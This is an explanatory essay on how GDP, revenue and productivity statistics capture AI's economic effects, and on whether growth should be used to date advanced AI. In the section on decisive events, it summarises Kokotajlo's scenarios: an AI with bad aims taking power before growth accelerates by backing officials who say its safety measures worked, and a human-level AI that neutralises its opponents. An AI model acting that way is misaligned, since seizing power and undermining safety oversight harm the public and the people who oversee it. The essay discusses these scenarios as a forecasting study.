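Official statistics show little effect of AI on productivity so far. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco research finding that underlying productivity gains are close to zero once the investment surge is excluded. Mismeasurement could explain that result only if it is large and, more importantly, growing. An error that lowers measured growth by 0.3 percentage points every year, both before and after AI, does not affect a comparison between the two periods.

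Economists had the same argument about the internet. Growth slowed in the mid-2000s as free digital services spread, and many people in Silicon Valley thought the statistics were wrong. Korinek and McKelvey report that Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) and Syverson (2017) found the mismeasurement was real but too small to explain the slowdown, and that it didn't match the pattern of slowdowns across countries. Korinek and McKelvey accept this, and do not claim that errors in measuring AI affect headline GDP much today.

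For a product whose price index misses a fall in price, the hidden growth is roughly

its share of GDP × ln(how many times cheaper it became)

The table uses this formula for the second and third rows. It leaves out Nvidia's missing profit, which is a problem with trade statistics.

| Possible gap | Growth missed (points a year) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Free content of all kinds | 0.22, or 0.13 more than before 2022 | Nakamura and colleagues |
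| Consumers' paid AI use | At most 0.12 | $14.2 billion of revenue in 2025, 13-fold price fall |
| Model training | About 0.27 | Korinek and McKelvey's spending figures, threefold gain in efficiency |

The second row is generous because the $14.2 billion is Brynjolfsson and colleagues' figure for worldwide consumer revenue. The third row is the most doubtful because it assumes that a model which takes a third of the computing to train counts as three times as much investment per unit of computing, whether or not anyone finds the model more useful. Together the new gaps come to about half a point a year. That would be larger than Goldman's estimate of 0.1 points for AI's net contribution to measured growth, so the statistics may be missing most of AI's current effect, though half a point is far too small to be a hidden boom.

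Larger estimates of missing output often come from weighting products by the time people spend on them. Nakamura and colleagues point out that by 2025, Americans spent nearly a third of their time online, but free digital content made up only about 3% of the economy by cost. Weighting productivity gains by time instead of cost makes the internet look about ten times as important. Time is a sensible weight for judging how people's lives have changed, but not for GDP, which measures production.

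Uncounted spending on reorganising firms could be the largest gap, because nobody has good data on it. Brookings cites research that found about $800 billion of uncounted business spending on intangible assets in 2003, around 7% of GDP at the time. If such spending stays at 7% of GDP, measured growth is about right. If it rises from 7% to 8% in a year, measured growth is roughly a percentage point too low. Today that rise would require an extra $320 billion of spending, equal to the full-time work of more than three million people at $100,000 each. For growth to be understated by another point the next year, firms would have to add the work of three million more people. AI is surely causing some reorganisation, but not on that scale.

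A full correction would also subtract harms that GDP ignores. Brookings mentions cyberattacks that AI makes easier, loss of privacy, and harm to writers and artists whose work trains the models.

Korinek and McKelvey argue that AI may eventually differ from earlier technologies. Better chips and free websites raised output only as far as people had time and attention to use them, which limited how much the statistics could miss. AI that replaces workers would not have that limit. But they add that AI's price might then fall more slowly, because buyers would compare it with human wages instead of with last year's model. Revenue would rise with output, and growth that now barely appears in GDP could show up suddenly.

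## What does it mean to say AI can do work worth trillions of dollars?

Estimates of the human work that AI could replace are far larger than anything in AI companies' accounts. *The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) estimated that AI tools already had skills for which American workers earn about $1.2 trillion a year. In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors that its market was worth more than $30 trillion a year.

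Suppose an employer pays its staff $100 for some work, and an AI service can do it equally well for $10. The work is worth $100 in wages, but AI revenue is only $10. The employer saves $90, but the economy's output rises by $90 only if the freed labour and money are used elsewhere.

### Wages for work that AI could do

The Iceberg Index adds up the first of these amounts, the wages. Chopra and colleagues describe 151 million American workers in 923 occupations by the more than 32,000 skills they use, and sort more than 13,000 AI tools by the same skills. A skill counts as automatable if a language model could use existing tools to perform it. For each occupation, they weight the skills by importance, automatability and prevalence to get the share of its wages exposed to AI.

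Computing and technology occupations account for 2.2% of American wages by this measure, or about $211 billion. Adding administrative, financial and professional work raises the share to 11.7%, the source of the $1.2 trillion figure. However, 11.7% of the $9.4 trillion given for the whole labour market is nearer $1.1 trillion. The dollar value also depends on the estimate of total pay. The fund manager Roger Montgomery puts total American employee compensation at about $13 trillion, and 11.7% of that would be $1.5 trillion.

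Chopra and colleagues call their estimate an upper bound in one respect, because they assume that a skill AI has demonstrated in one setting transfers to others. They call it conservative in another, because they leave out robots and count only tools on the market in 2025, not the abilities of the best models.

Two checks were made of the method, but neither tests the $1.2 trillion estimate. The first found that workers often move between occupations with similar skills, which supports the list of skills but not the judgment of which skills AI can perform. The second sorted states into three groups by exposure and again by use of Anthropic's Claude, and 69% of states landed in the same group both times. That comparison used only the 2.2% exposure in technology occupations.

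Employers also can't always stop paying exposed wages. If AI can do two-fifths of each analyst's work, a firm with five analysts might manage with three, but a firm with one still needs that person and gains only if they have other useful work to do. Chopra and colleagues compare the index to a map of earthquake risk and stress that it predicts neither job losses nor the speed of adoption.

### Total addressable markets

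A total addressable market, or TAM, is the yearly revenue a company would have if it captured all of the market it could serve. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's $30 trillion market size estimate shows how far AI's funny numbers*, explains that Anthropic's reported $30 trillion figure starts from all the work AI models could complete, rather than a category such as business software. That choice accounts for most of the figure's size. The analyst Ben Bajarin, quoted by Fried (2026) in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, puts spending on business software outside China at almost $1.5 trillion a year, about a twentieth of Anthropic's figure.

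AI would be a $30 trillion market only if it did all of this work and cost as much as the people who do it now. At that price, customers would save nothing, so few would switch unless the AI were better or faster. If AI cost a tenth as much, all AI companies together would earn $3 trillion for the same work. Customers would probably buy more work at the lower price, so revenue could be higher, but nobody knows how much more they would buy.

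SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, claimed a market of $28.5 trillion when it went public earlier in 2026. Fortune (2026) lists $22.7 trillion of that as business applications and $2.4 trillion as AI infrastructure. Companies that make applications pay for infrastructure out of their sales, so the total may count some of the same money twice.

Past estimates of this kind have been poor guides to sales. In 2019 Uber claimed a market of $6 trillion by valuing every mile that people travelled by car or public transport worldwide. Five years later its revenue was about $44 billion, less than 1% of that. Anthropic reportedly aims for close to $200 billion in annual sales by the end of the decade, which is also less than 1% of its $30 trillion estimate.

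Nolan compares the $30 trillion with American GDP and with the value of the American stock market. The first comparison mixes sales with value added, and the second mixes a flow with a stock.

The finance professor Aswath Damodaran instead works backwards from a company's price to the revenue it would need. Damodaran (2026), in *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!*, calls market size a "gaming tool" in the hands of founders and bankers, and dismisses their $22 trillion estimate for xAI as fiction. He assumes that Anthropic will keep 30% of revenue as profit after tax and that investors require a return of 10% a year. To be worth $2 trillion, Anthropic would then need close to $1.2 trillion of yearly revenue if the market matures in ten years. That revenue sounds modest as 4% of the $30 trillion, but it is six times the company's reported target for the end of the decade.

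### Benchmarks tied to GDP

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models on realistic office work from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work. By October 2025, the best models were approaching the experts in the quality of their work, and scores were improving roughly linearly.

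The test uses GDP only to choose sectors, so a model that matches experts on half of the tasks can't necessarily produce half of GDP, or even half of the output of those 44 occupations. Patwardhan and colleagues also found that models did better when given more context. In a real job, someone has to gather that context, and gathering it can be a large part of the work.

A test like this becomes more useful when it helps to estimate cost savings, which Patwardhan and colleagues also examined for models working under human oversight. Suppose a task takes an expert seven hours at $60 an hour, or $420, and a model attempts it for $2. It's tempting to report a saving of more than 99%. But if an expert needs an hour to check the result and has to redo the whole task half of the time, the average cost is

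$2 + $60 + (0.5 × $420) = $272

The saving is then 35%. If the model succeeds 90% of the time, the average cost falls to $104 and the saving rises to 75%. Most of the remaining cost is human labour, so a cheaper model would barely reduce the average cost.

### Hulten's theorem

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten showed how to turn improvements at individual firms into a gain for the whole economy:

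productivity growth of the economy = sum over all firms of (firm's sales ÷ GDP) × (firm's productivity growth)

The weights are sales divided by GDP. This ratio is misleading as a measure of a company's share of the economy, but it is the correct weight here, as the supply chain from electricity to legal advice shows. The AI lab sold 80, bought 50 of computing and added 30 of value, and GDP was 300. If the lab becomes 1% more productive, it can supply the same service with 1% less of everything, which saves 0.5 of computing and 0.3 of its own staff and equipment. The total saving of 0.8 is 0.27% of GDP, the same as 80/300 × 1%. Weighting by value added would give only 0.1%, because it leaves out the saving in computing.

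The weights in that economy add up to 1.8, so if all five firms become 1% more productive, GDP rises by 1.8%. The rise exceeds 1% because the law firm benefits from its own improvement and also from cheaper software, whose maker benefits from cheaper access to the model, and so on up the chain.

The theorem depends on strong conditions: prices must reflect costs, the savings must be small, and the freed workers and equipment must be put to equally valuable uses. The last condition also determined whether $90 of savings became $90 of output.

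To estimate the effect of AI on the firms that use it, economists apply the same reasoning to tasks instead of firms. Each task's weight is what the economy spends on doing it, as a share of GDP. Tasks don't buy from each other, so these weights add up to 100%, and the formula becomes

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × cost saving on those tasks

### From 0.7% to 6.8%

Two forecasts from 2024 used this formula, and their results differed by a factor of ten. MIT economist Daron Acemoglu predicted a small gain in total factor productivity (TFP) over ten years, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel predicted a large one. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists their inputs side by side.

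Acemoglu starts with tasks that make up 20% of GDP and that AI could affect. He expects firms to find it profitable to use AI for 23% of them, which leaves 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of GDP. He estimates that AI saves 27% of labour costs on those tasks. Labour is 53.5% of their total cost, which therefore falls by 0.27 × 0.535 = 14.4%. The productivity gain is 4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07% a year.

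Aghion and Bunel estimate that AI could do tasks worth 60% of GDP and that using it would be profitable for half of them, or 30% of GDP. They put the labour saving on those tasks at 40% and labour's share of costs at 57%, so costs fall by 22.8%. Multiplying 30% by 22.8% gives a gain of 6.8% over ten years, or nearly 0.7% a year. The last two rows below apply both sets of inputs to today's American GDP of about $32 trillion.

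| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could affect, share of GDP | 20% | 60% |
| Share of these that are profitable | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour cost | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of cost | 53.5% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| Wages for tasks AI could affect | $3.4 trillion | $10.9 trillion |
| Yearly gain in output at the end | $0.2 trillion | $2.2 trillion |

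Acemoglu's forecast has a reputation for pessimism, but it implies that AI could affect work worth $3.4 trillion in wages, nearly three times the Iceberg Index's figure. A headline about this forecast could sound alarming or exciting if it used the $3.4 trillion, or dull if it used the $0.2 trillion.

The gap between the two forecasts comes from differences in all three inputs, which the formula multiplies together. If we start from Acemoglu's figures and change one input at a time, raising the share of tasks to 60% gives a gain of 2.0%, raising the profitable share to 50% gives 1.4%, and raising the labour saving to 40% gives 1.0%. Acemoglu's inputs now look too low. His 27% labour saving came from experiments with AI tools from 2023 or earlier, and AI has become much better and cheaper since. But Aghion and Bunel's inputs may still be wrong, because a firm's savings also depend on how much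 checking and reorganising the work requires.

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) work through three scenarios for 2030 rather than choosing one set of inputs. The scenarios raise productivity by 0.7%, 3.1% and 13.4% over six years. Comparing their inputs with Acemoglu's requires care with units. In the most modest scenario, the logarithm of a task's cost falls by 0.30, which is equivalent to producing 35% more per dollar or cutting the cost by 26%. Entering 35% instead of 26% in Acemoglu's formula would make this scenario look more optimistic than his, although its cost saving is almost identical.

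### Bottlenecks

Hulten's theorem is exact only for small changes, because its weights shift as costs fall. If AI makes some tasks much cheaper, most spending may end up going to the others.

The table shows output if AI makes half of all tasks, by cost, much cheaper and all freed workers move to useful work. In the middle column, each half of the tasks keeps its starting weight of 50%, however cheap the AI-affected half becomes. In the last column, every product needs both halves in fixed proportions, as a house needs both a design and a roof.

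| Half of all tasks become | Output, constant weights | Output, fixed proportions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times cheaper | 1.4 times as large | 1.3 times as large |
| 10 times cheaper | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 1,000 times cheaper | 32 times | 2.0 times |

The two columns are close when cost halves but far apart when it falls a thousandfold. With fixed proportions, output can at most double, because the other half of the work still takes as many people per unit of output as before. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) mentions several likely bottlenecks, including land, natural resources and the pace of organisational and political change.

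How much this matters depends on the size of the change. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI affects 30% of tasks and cuts their cost by about 55%. Multiplying the inputs gives a gain of 14.4%, while their full model gives 13.4%. That one-point error is small compared with the gap between the extreme and modest scenarios, so for forecasts to 2030 it makes more sense to debate the inputs than the theorem. The theorem would matter more if AI made most cognitive work nearly free.

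### Industries that do not exist yet

The economist Arnold Kling thinks these forecasts can be much too low. EconoTimes' *Arnold Kling Questions TAM Calculations for AI's Economic Effects* summarises a post of 24 October 2026 in which he compares them to a startup's market-size slide. In his example, AI applies to 20% of industries, helps with 50% of their tasks and improves productivity on those tasks by 90%. Multiplying these gives a total productivity gain of 9%, or less than 1% a year over a decade. He objects that the figures cover only industries that already exist. In 1900 fewer than 15% of American households had indoor plumbing, so the same method might have put the market for washing machines at zero.

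His other example is Ford's assembly line, which from December 1913 cut the time to make a car from 12 hours to 90 minutes. Cars were a small part of GDP in 1913 and a much larger part by the mid-1920s. Suppose cars started at 1% of GDP and their cost fell eightfold, in line with the labour time. With the starting weight, the gain is 1% × ln 8, or 2.1%. If cars rose steadily to 4% of GDP as they became cheaper, the average weight would be 2.5% and the gain 5.2%. So a fixed weight underestimates the gain when people respond to lower prices by spending more on the product, and overestimates it when a bottleneck shrinks the product's share. For a product that doesn't exist yet, the starting weight is zero, so the estimated gain is zero however much the cost falls.

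Kling's objection is strong against forecasts that span several decades. It is weaker against the ten-year forecasts of Acemoglu and of Aghion and Bunel, though cars show that an industry can grow a lot in that time. A new industry's sales also overstate its contribution, since some of its workers and its customers' spending come from older industries. Kling offers no estimate of his own, and it's hard to see how he could, so his argument is mainly a reason to expect more upside than the formula gives.

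His 9% also depends on what a 90% improvement means. If it means that workers produce 1.9 times as much per hour, costs fall by 47% and the formula gives 4.7%. The formula gives 9% only if costs fall by 90%.

### Does low revenue show that AI is weak?

A sceptic could also respond to the trillion-dollar figures by arguing that if AI could really do much of the world's work, the companies that sell it would have captured far more of the world's wages. People earn roughly $60 trillion a year from work, if labour receives about half of world GDP. The latest annual revenue run rates of Anthropic and OpenAI add up to about $131 billion, or 0.2% of that.

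Only if AI costs as much as people for the same work does the 0.2% measure how much work AI does. The next table shows how much work the same $131 billion would buy at lower prices.

| Price of AI, relative to wages | Work done, at human wages | Share of world wages |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.13 trillion | 0.2% |
| 10% | $1.3 trillion | 2.2% |
| 1% | $13 trillion | 22% |

The lower rows are certainly too high as estimates of the human work that AI now replaces. Many people use AI for things nobody was ever paid to do, and much of the remaining use only helps workers who still do the job. But the same revenue is consistent with amounts of work that differ by a factor of a hundred, so we can't determine the amount from revenue alone.

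Jones and Tonetti point out that elevator operators and typists were once everywhere and that software and simple machines now handle most of their tasks. Elevator makers don't collect the operators' old wages every year, because competition keeps the price of a control panel close to what it costs to make. The sceptical argument would therefore imply that the automatic elevator is a weak technology, even though it took over most of the operators' work.

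Slow adoption has a similar effect. Fried reports that half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but that this spending made up less than 0.1% of these customers' expenses in the third quarter of 2026. That could mean that Claude is of little use to them or that they have barely started using it. The growth rate favours the second explanation, since Anthropic's revenue rose about twelvefold in a year and it is hard to believe that its models became twelve times as capable. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI and still expect it to affect GDP only with long and variable lags. Someone can therefore believe that AI is very capable and still expect low revenue for now.

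The sceptical argument does succeed against a stronger claim, that AI can already replace workers cheaply and easily. If AI could do all of the Iceberg Index's $1.2 trillion of work at a tenth of the cost, American employers would be giving up more than $1 trillion a year in savings, about a quarter of US corporate profits. Some firms are slow, but their competitors would soon go after savings that large. Much of the work must therefore be harder to hand over than a list of skills suggests, or the costs of checking and reorganising it must use up much of the savings.

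## Should economic growth be used to define or date advanced AI?

When a capable technology is adopted slowly, its capability may not show up in growth statistics or revenue. Forecasters still often define advanced AI by how fast it would make the economy grow, because growth can be stated as a number, unlike phrases such as "human-level AI".

### Thresholds in growth and profit

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote an influential forecast for the foundation Open Philanthropy, defined "transformative AI" as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes this as more or less the standard definition. Open Philanthropy's report on growth shortens it to AI that drives world output to grow by about 20–30% a year, which requires the growth to actually happen.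 A model that is still in a lab while the world economy grows by 3% could therefore meet Cotra's definition years before people put it to work and it meets the report's.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the economic arguments, defines explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds 130% of its highest previous level. Using the previous peak as the baseline excludes recoveries. If a disaster cuts output from 100 to 70, a rebound to 95 is 36% growth without any new technology.

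The alignment researcher Paul Christiano used economic growth to describe "takeoff speed", or how suddenly powerful AI arrives. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he expects a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. The word "slow" can mislead, since doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, far above the roughly 10% that East Asian economies reached in their fastest decades.

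Some people use lower thresholds. In the 2025 Epoch AI podcast *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, the researchers Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil compared their forecasts by asking when GDP growth would stay above 5%. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, prefers "the world growing at 10 percent", as quoted in Tangermann's *Microsoft CEO Admits That AI Is Generating Basically No Value*.

| Threshold | Growth per year | Time for output to double |
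|---|---|---|
| World economy today | About 3% | 23 years |
| Barnett and Erdil's milestone | 5% | 14 years |
| Nadella's benchmark | 10% | 7 years |
| Christiano's first doubling | 19% | 4 years |
| Cotra's transformative AI | 20–30% | 2.6–3.8 years |
| Explosive growth | 30% | 2.6 years |
| Christiano's second doubling | 100% | 1 year |

Christiano's test can also classify smooth progress as a fast takeoff, according to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*. Suppose the part of the economy that AI drives starts out tiny and quadruples every year, while everything else grows by 3%. World growth in successive years is then 4%, 5%, 12%, 36% and 100%. Output rises by only 67% in the four years before the one-year doubling, so the takeoff counts as fast even though the AI part's growth rate never changed. If the AI part tripled every year instead, the takeoff would count as slow. The threshold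 is about 3.2-fold growth a year.

Microsoft and OpenAI needed a contractual definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) because Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were due to lapse once OpenAI achieved it. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, a definition that a court would struggle to apply. Willison (2026) traces the clause's history in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. According to The Information, a 2023 agreement counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profit that its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion. The Decoder noted that OpenAI was losing money and expected no annual profit until 2029. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration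 of AGI. New terms in April 2026 made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft independent of its technological progress, from which Willison infers that the clause is dead.

The $100 billion profit threshold was a poor description of technology. It had no time limit, so a company earning $10 billion a year from an unchanging product would reach it in ten years. At its latest pace, Nvidia earns that much in less than five months. A lab with an extraordinary model might never reach the threshold if a rival's model were equally good, because competition would push prices down towards cost. The threshold makes more sense as a contract term, since it fixed the point at which the early investors had received everything they were owed.

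### Decisive events before growth

Kokotajlo wants forecasters to predict when AI will reach the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, instead of when economic growth will speed up. AI capabilities would cause both, but the two might require different capabilities and follow them after different delays. He argues that anyone who expects both to happen at the same time has to explain why the capabilities and delays should match.

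One reason advanced AI might arrive before economic growth speeds up is that new abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. Speeding up the whole economy means automating many jobs, so the AI has to be cheaper than the people who do them. But a political faction could benefit greatly from a single brilliant AI adviser that costs $1 million a day to run. That advantage might not last long. If the cost fell 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI found for AI in general, the adviser would cost about $77,000 a day after one year, $6,000 after two and $460 after three, which is less than many professionals earn.

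Another reason is that AI may be able to take power before growth speeds up. To speed up growth, companies have to design new products, build factories and displace established competitors, and regulators may hold them back. Kokotajlo's example of a faster takeover is Hernán Cortés, who conquered Mexico in two years. An AI with bad aims might not even need a conquest. If the few people who worry about it are already struggling to be heard, it only has to help the officials and companies who say its safety measures worked.

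Other scenarios don't require AI to have aims of its own. Rival governments could keep their best systems off the market, so that powerful AI exists but generates no sales. Persuasion tools could damage public debate until nobody can agree on how to govern AI. Research tools could improve so quickly that by the time one generation of technology reaches the wider economy, a much more dangerous one already exists.

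Kokotajlo also offers a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers dominated the oceans and directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies. But world output was still close to its ancient trend, and growth only picked up strongly around 1850. People outside Europe who waited for world growth to accelerate would have lost control long before it did.

He thinks the speed of takeoff has little to do with growth either, and prefers to ask whether small failures give warning before large ones, whether many different AI systems and projects are involved, how alarmed people are, and how strange the world has become. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* ends with two hypothetical cases. In one, everyone sees AI coming for years, but deployment lags so much that world growth jumps from 3% to 300%. In the other, a government suddenly builds a human-level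 AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI quickly neutralises its opponents, but its cost and various restrictions keep growth gradual, so the takeoff would count as slow under Christiano's test.

Kokotajlo says his arguments are not conclusive and that the point of no return could come years after growth accelerates. His main claim, that growth is a noisy guide to the date, only requires that either event could plausibly come first. He also thinks the point of no return will probably come first, but that depends on how likely each scenario is, and listing more scenarios doesn't settle that.

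### Replies to Kokotajlo

In his reply, Barnett strengthened the argument by pointing out that technological revolutions generally come before the productivity growth they cause, and by quoting the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt on the early dip in output that the productivity J-curve also describes. His later use of 5% growth as a milestone is compatible with this, as long as the milestone dates AI's economic effects and not its invention.

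According to Kokotajlo's own review of the essay a year later, Christiano was not persuaded. Christiano still expected growth to accelerate first, partly because AI products take much less time to develop than earlier products did. If companies can deploy a model within months, it can affect the economy before a substantially better one exists. The underlying disagreement is about whether weaker systems will have transformed the world by the time powerful AI arrives, as Christiano thinks they will.

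In the comments on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, one reader also objected to the historical precedent, arguing that growth was already unusual by 1700. The UK's population had grown by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, fast for the time, and by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700. Someone who watched the leading countries instead of the whole world would therefore have had some warning. Kokotajlo agreed that the leading countries' GDP is the better measure and that the precedent supports him less than he had thought. He still held that the decisive changes came before the acceleration was clear. That is still a reasonable position, because a rise of a quarter of a percentage point would have been very hard to recognise at the time.

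### The case for GDP

GDP does have the advantage of being harder to game than tests of AI. A lab can train a model on problems that resemble a benchmark, but it cannot do the same with national accounts, which government statisticians compile and which cover millions of firms. Nadella called AI companies' own announcements of AGI "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and according to The Decoder, he points to growth because developed countries are growing at about 2% a year and show no sign of a transformed economy. GDP also includes the parts of AI adoption that tests leave out, such as checking the work and persuading customers to buy it.

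GDP is hard to game, but it can still give false alarms. A data center boom adds to growth before anyone has used the computers, and a large enough one could push a country's growth past 5% for a year or two, though no construction boom could push it to 30%. A higher threshold is a more reliable sign of AI's effects, but it would be reached later, perhaps after the events people wanted to anticipate.

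Growth can also stay low for reasons that have little to do with the technology. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* raises the possibility that governments keep AI out of housing and medicine while it becomes very strong elsewhere. It also gives the example of computers replacing typists, which would have shown up in counts of jobs by occupation but not in GDP.

### Goods that become cheap lose weight

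Some forecasters argue that AI progress should be smooth because real GDP has grown smoothly through electricity, computers and the internet. Wentworth (2021), in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, replies that the curve is smooth largely because of how statisticians calculate real GDP. In his example, an economy makes three units of apples and three of brass, each at $1 a unit. An invention cuts the price of brass to 10 cents, and people buy 15 units of it and still three of apples. Output has tripled at the old prices, from $6 to $18, but has risen by 36% at the new prices, from $3.30 to $4.50. Goods that become very cheap count for little at the new prices, so long-run growth at recent prices mostly reflects goods that technology has not transformed. He argues that the curve would still look smooth after a huge jump in AI.

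As Wentworth acknowledges, official US figures are not calculated this way. In 1996 the BEA switched to chaining, which uses each period's own prices, and commenters on his essay pointed out that this is now common elsewhere. To see the effect of chaining, suppose the same invention happens four years in a row. Each year, the price of brass falls to a tenth of what it was and people buy five times as much, while apples stay the same. The table shows growth in real GDP.

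| Year | At the first prices | At the last prices | Chained in small steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200% | 0.04% | 95% |
| 2 | 333% | 0.2% | 53% |
| 3 | 385% | 1.0% | 28% |
| 4 | 397% | 4.9% | 14% |

The first invention shows up clearly in chained GDP, so Wentworth's claim that a jump would be invisible is too strong for American data. But although brass technology improves equally every year, chained growth falls from 95% to 14% because people spend a shrinking share of their money on brass. Brass starts at half of all spending in the example, whereas AI accounts for less than 1% today, so a jump in what AI can do would barely show up unless it also lowered the price of things people spend a lot on, such as health care.

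Wentworth's narrower conclusion, that smooth GDP in the past is weak evidence that technology progressed smoothly, therefore holds up. Horii's *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (2024) reaches a related result with a formal model in which steady measured growth does not require the quantity, quality or variety of goods to grow exponentially.

### Full automation and measured growth

Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, thinks that measured growth after full automation could be far faster or far slower than people expect, and possibly slower than today's. He still takes seriously the intuitive argument that growth would explode if machines could do everything. Suppose robots make all goods, including more robots. If a robot can build five robots a year and society devotes a fifth of output to building them, the number of robots and the economy's output grow by 0.2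 × 5 = 100% a year. Trammell sees no obvious low ceiling on how fast machines could copy themselves, since some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year.

Real GDP growth can fall even as people become better off, because it is an average of the growth rates of different goods, weighted by how much people spend on each. In one of Trammell's examples, an economy produces only food, and output grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents string quartets, whose supply grows by 1% a year. As people get more food, they value extra food less and spend a larger share of their money on music. When music reaches half of spending, GDP growth is 3%, and it eventually approaches 1%, even though everyone has as much food as before and music too. Banning music would raise measured growth but make people worse off.

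Trammell's mechanism differs from the usual bottleneck argument, in which tasks that only humans can do hold back the rest. Jones and Tonetti find that such "weak links" make growth accelerate remarkably slowly even when machines do most tasks. Trammell's mechanism doesn't require any human-only tasks, because machines could make every existing good in enormous quantities while people shift their spending to newer goods that are still scarce.

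Trammell estimates about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as land or the human touch, permanently limits growth. Adding the slower outcomes of full automation, he gives even odds that growth never exceeds ten times today's rate, which is Cotra's threshold for transformative AI. By his estimate, a world that automated nearly everything could easily fail to meet a growth-based definition when checked against GDP data. *Explosive growth from AI automation* gives about even odds that growth passes 30% this century.

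Anton Korinek, who reviewed Open Philanthropy's report, responded to its framing by asking "growth in what?" In *Comments on GWP Growth*, he notes that economists defined GDP from a human-centred perspective. GDP can therefore be a sensible measure of what people get from an economy but a bad measure of what its machines can do.

### What happened in 2026

By the end of 2026, AI could do things that many forecasters had expected only from very advanced systems. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which had been open since 1991, and in November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. AI also wrote most of the code at the leading labs. But its measured effect on aggregate productivity was still small. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the real volume of answers from AI models had been growing about 39-fold a year, while American GDP growth stayed moderate.

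It would be surprising if AI's work on proofs and on the labs' own code had noticeably raised GDP. Proofs aren't sold, so the national accounts value them, like training runs, only at what they cost to produce. The labs' coding is also a tiny share of the economy. Suppose the leading labs employ 20,000 engineers and researchers at $500,000 each, or $10 billion in total. If AI doubled what all of them produce, and GDP counted the extra work at the value of their pay, American GDP would rise by 0.03%. The same doubling could greatly speed up the development of AI, so Kokotajlo's scenario, in which research tools advance faster than the economy, looks more plausible now than it did in 2020.

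These results count heavily against one of the inferences Kokotajlo criticised, that advanced AI must be far away because it would otherwise already be adding noticeably to growth. Productivity statistics were flat in 2026, when AI could already settle famous mathematical problems. The results don't show that decisive events will come before growth accelerates, because proving a theorem is not a point of no return.

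Christiano's side did less well on the test than on the reasoning behind it. If world output grew 3% in both 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow about 37% in both 2027 and 2028 to complete a four-year doubling by the end of 2028. Anyone who expects powerful AI that soon should probably not expect a slow takeoff as he defines it. But he was right that AI companies can bring products to market quickly. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter of 2026, a pace of 4.7-fold a year. If all AI-driven output grew that fast, its growth would exceed the 3.2-fold line that separates slow from fast takeoffs in the earlier example, though one company's revenue is a rough guide to the whole.

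Low measured growth is better evidence about AI's effects than about its capabilities. Through 2026, AI had not made most Americans much richer, whatever proofs it had produced. Trammell accepts that GDP tracks prosperity well when we compare countries, or good and bad years in the same country. He also thinks growth may be a fair proxy for how fast the world seems to be changing, if people's attention roughly follows their spending.

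Economic growth is a much weaker indicator of how dangerous AI is, because a harmful use of AI needs few users and no sales. In 2020 Kokotajlo counted dozens of actors who could already cause an existential catastrophe and none who could speed up the growth of the world economy.

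## Which indicators track the spread of AI capability?

Economic growth reflects many influences besides AI, so measuring how far AI has spread requires narrower indicators. A good indicator changes when people use AI more widely or more deeply, and does not change otherwise.

Job cuts that employers attribute to AI are a widely quoted but poor indicator of how far AI capability has spread. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which show that employers attributed a record 38,579 announced job cuts to AI in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October. AI use surely didn't fall by 97% in five months. More likely, employers began to give other reasons for their cuts. The count also leaves out companies that use AI to avoid hiring, so AI could take over a lot of work without changing the count.

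### From capability to productivity

Soto and colleagues at the Federal Reserve sort public indicators by the usual stages of a general-purpose technology, from capability and cost, through investment and adoption, to productivity and employment. Early indicators are timely but can rise before anyone uses the technology, while late ones show its effects mixed with those of other factors.

For capability, Soto and colleagues use a measure from the evaluation group METR. METR records how long software and machine learning tasks take human experts, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half of the time. That length has been doubling every several months. The measure rises when a lab releases a better model, before any customer has tried it, and doesn't include the cost of connecting the model to a firm's own systems.

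Cost indicators include the price of AI chips per unit of computing and the export price of Korean memory chips. The Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix supply about 70% of the world's DRAM, the main type of computer memory. The two prices can move in opposite directions if computing gets cheaper while memory gets scarcer. Memory prices also respond to demand for phones and laptops, so they are a noisy indicator of AI's spread.

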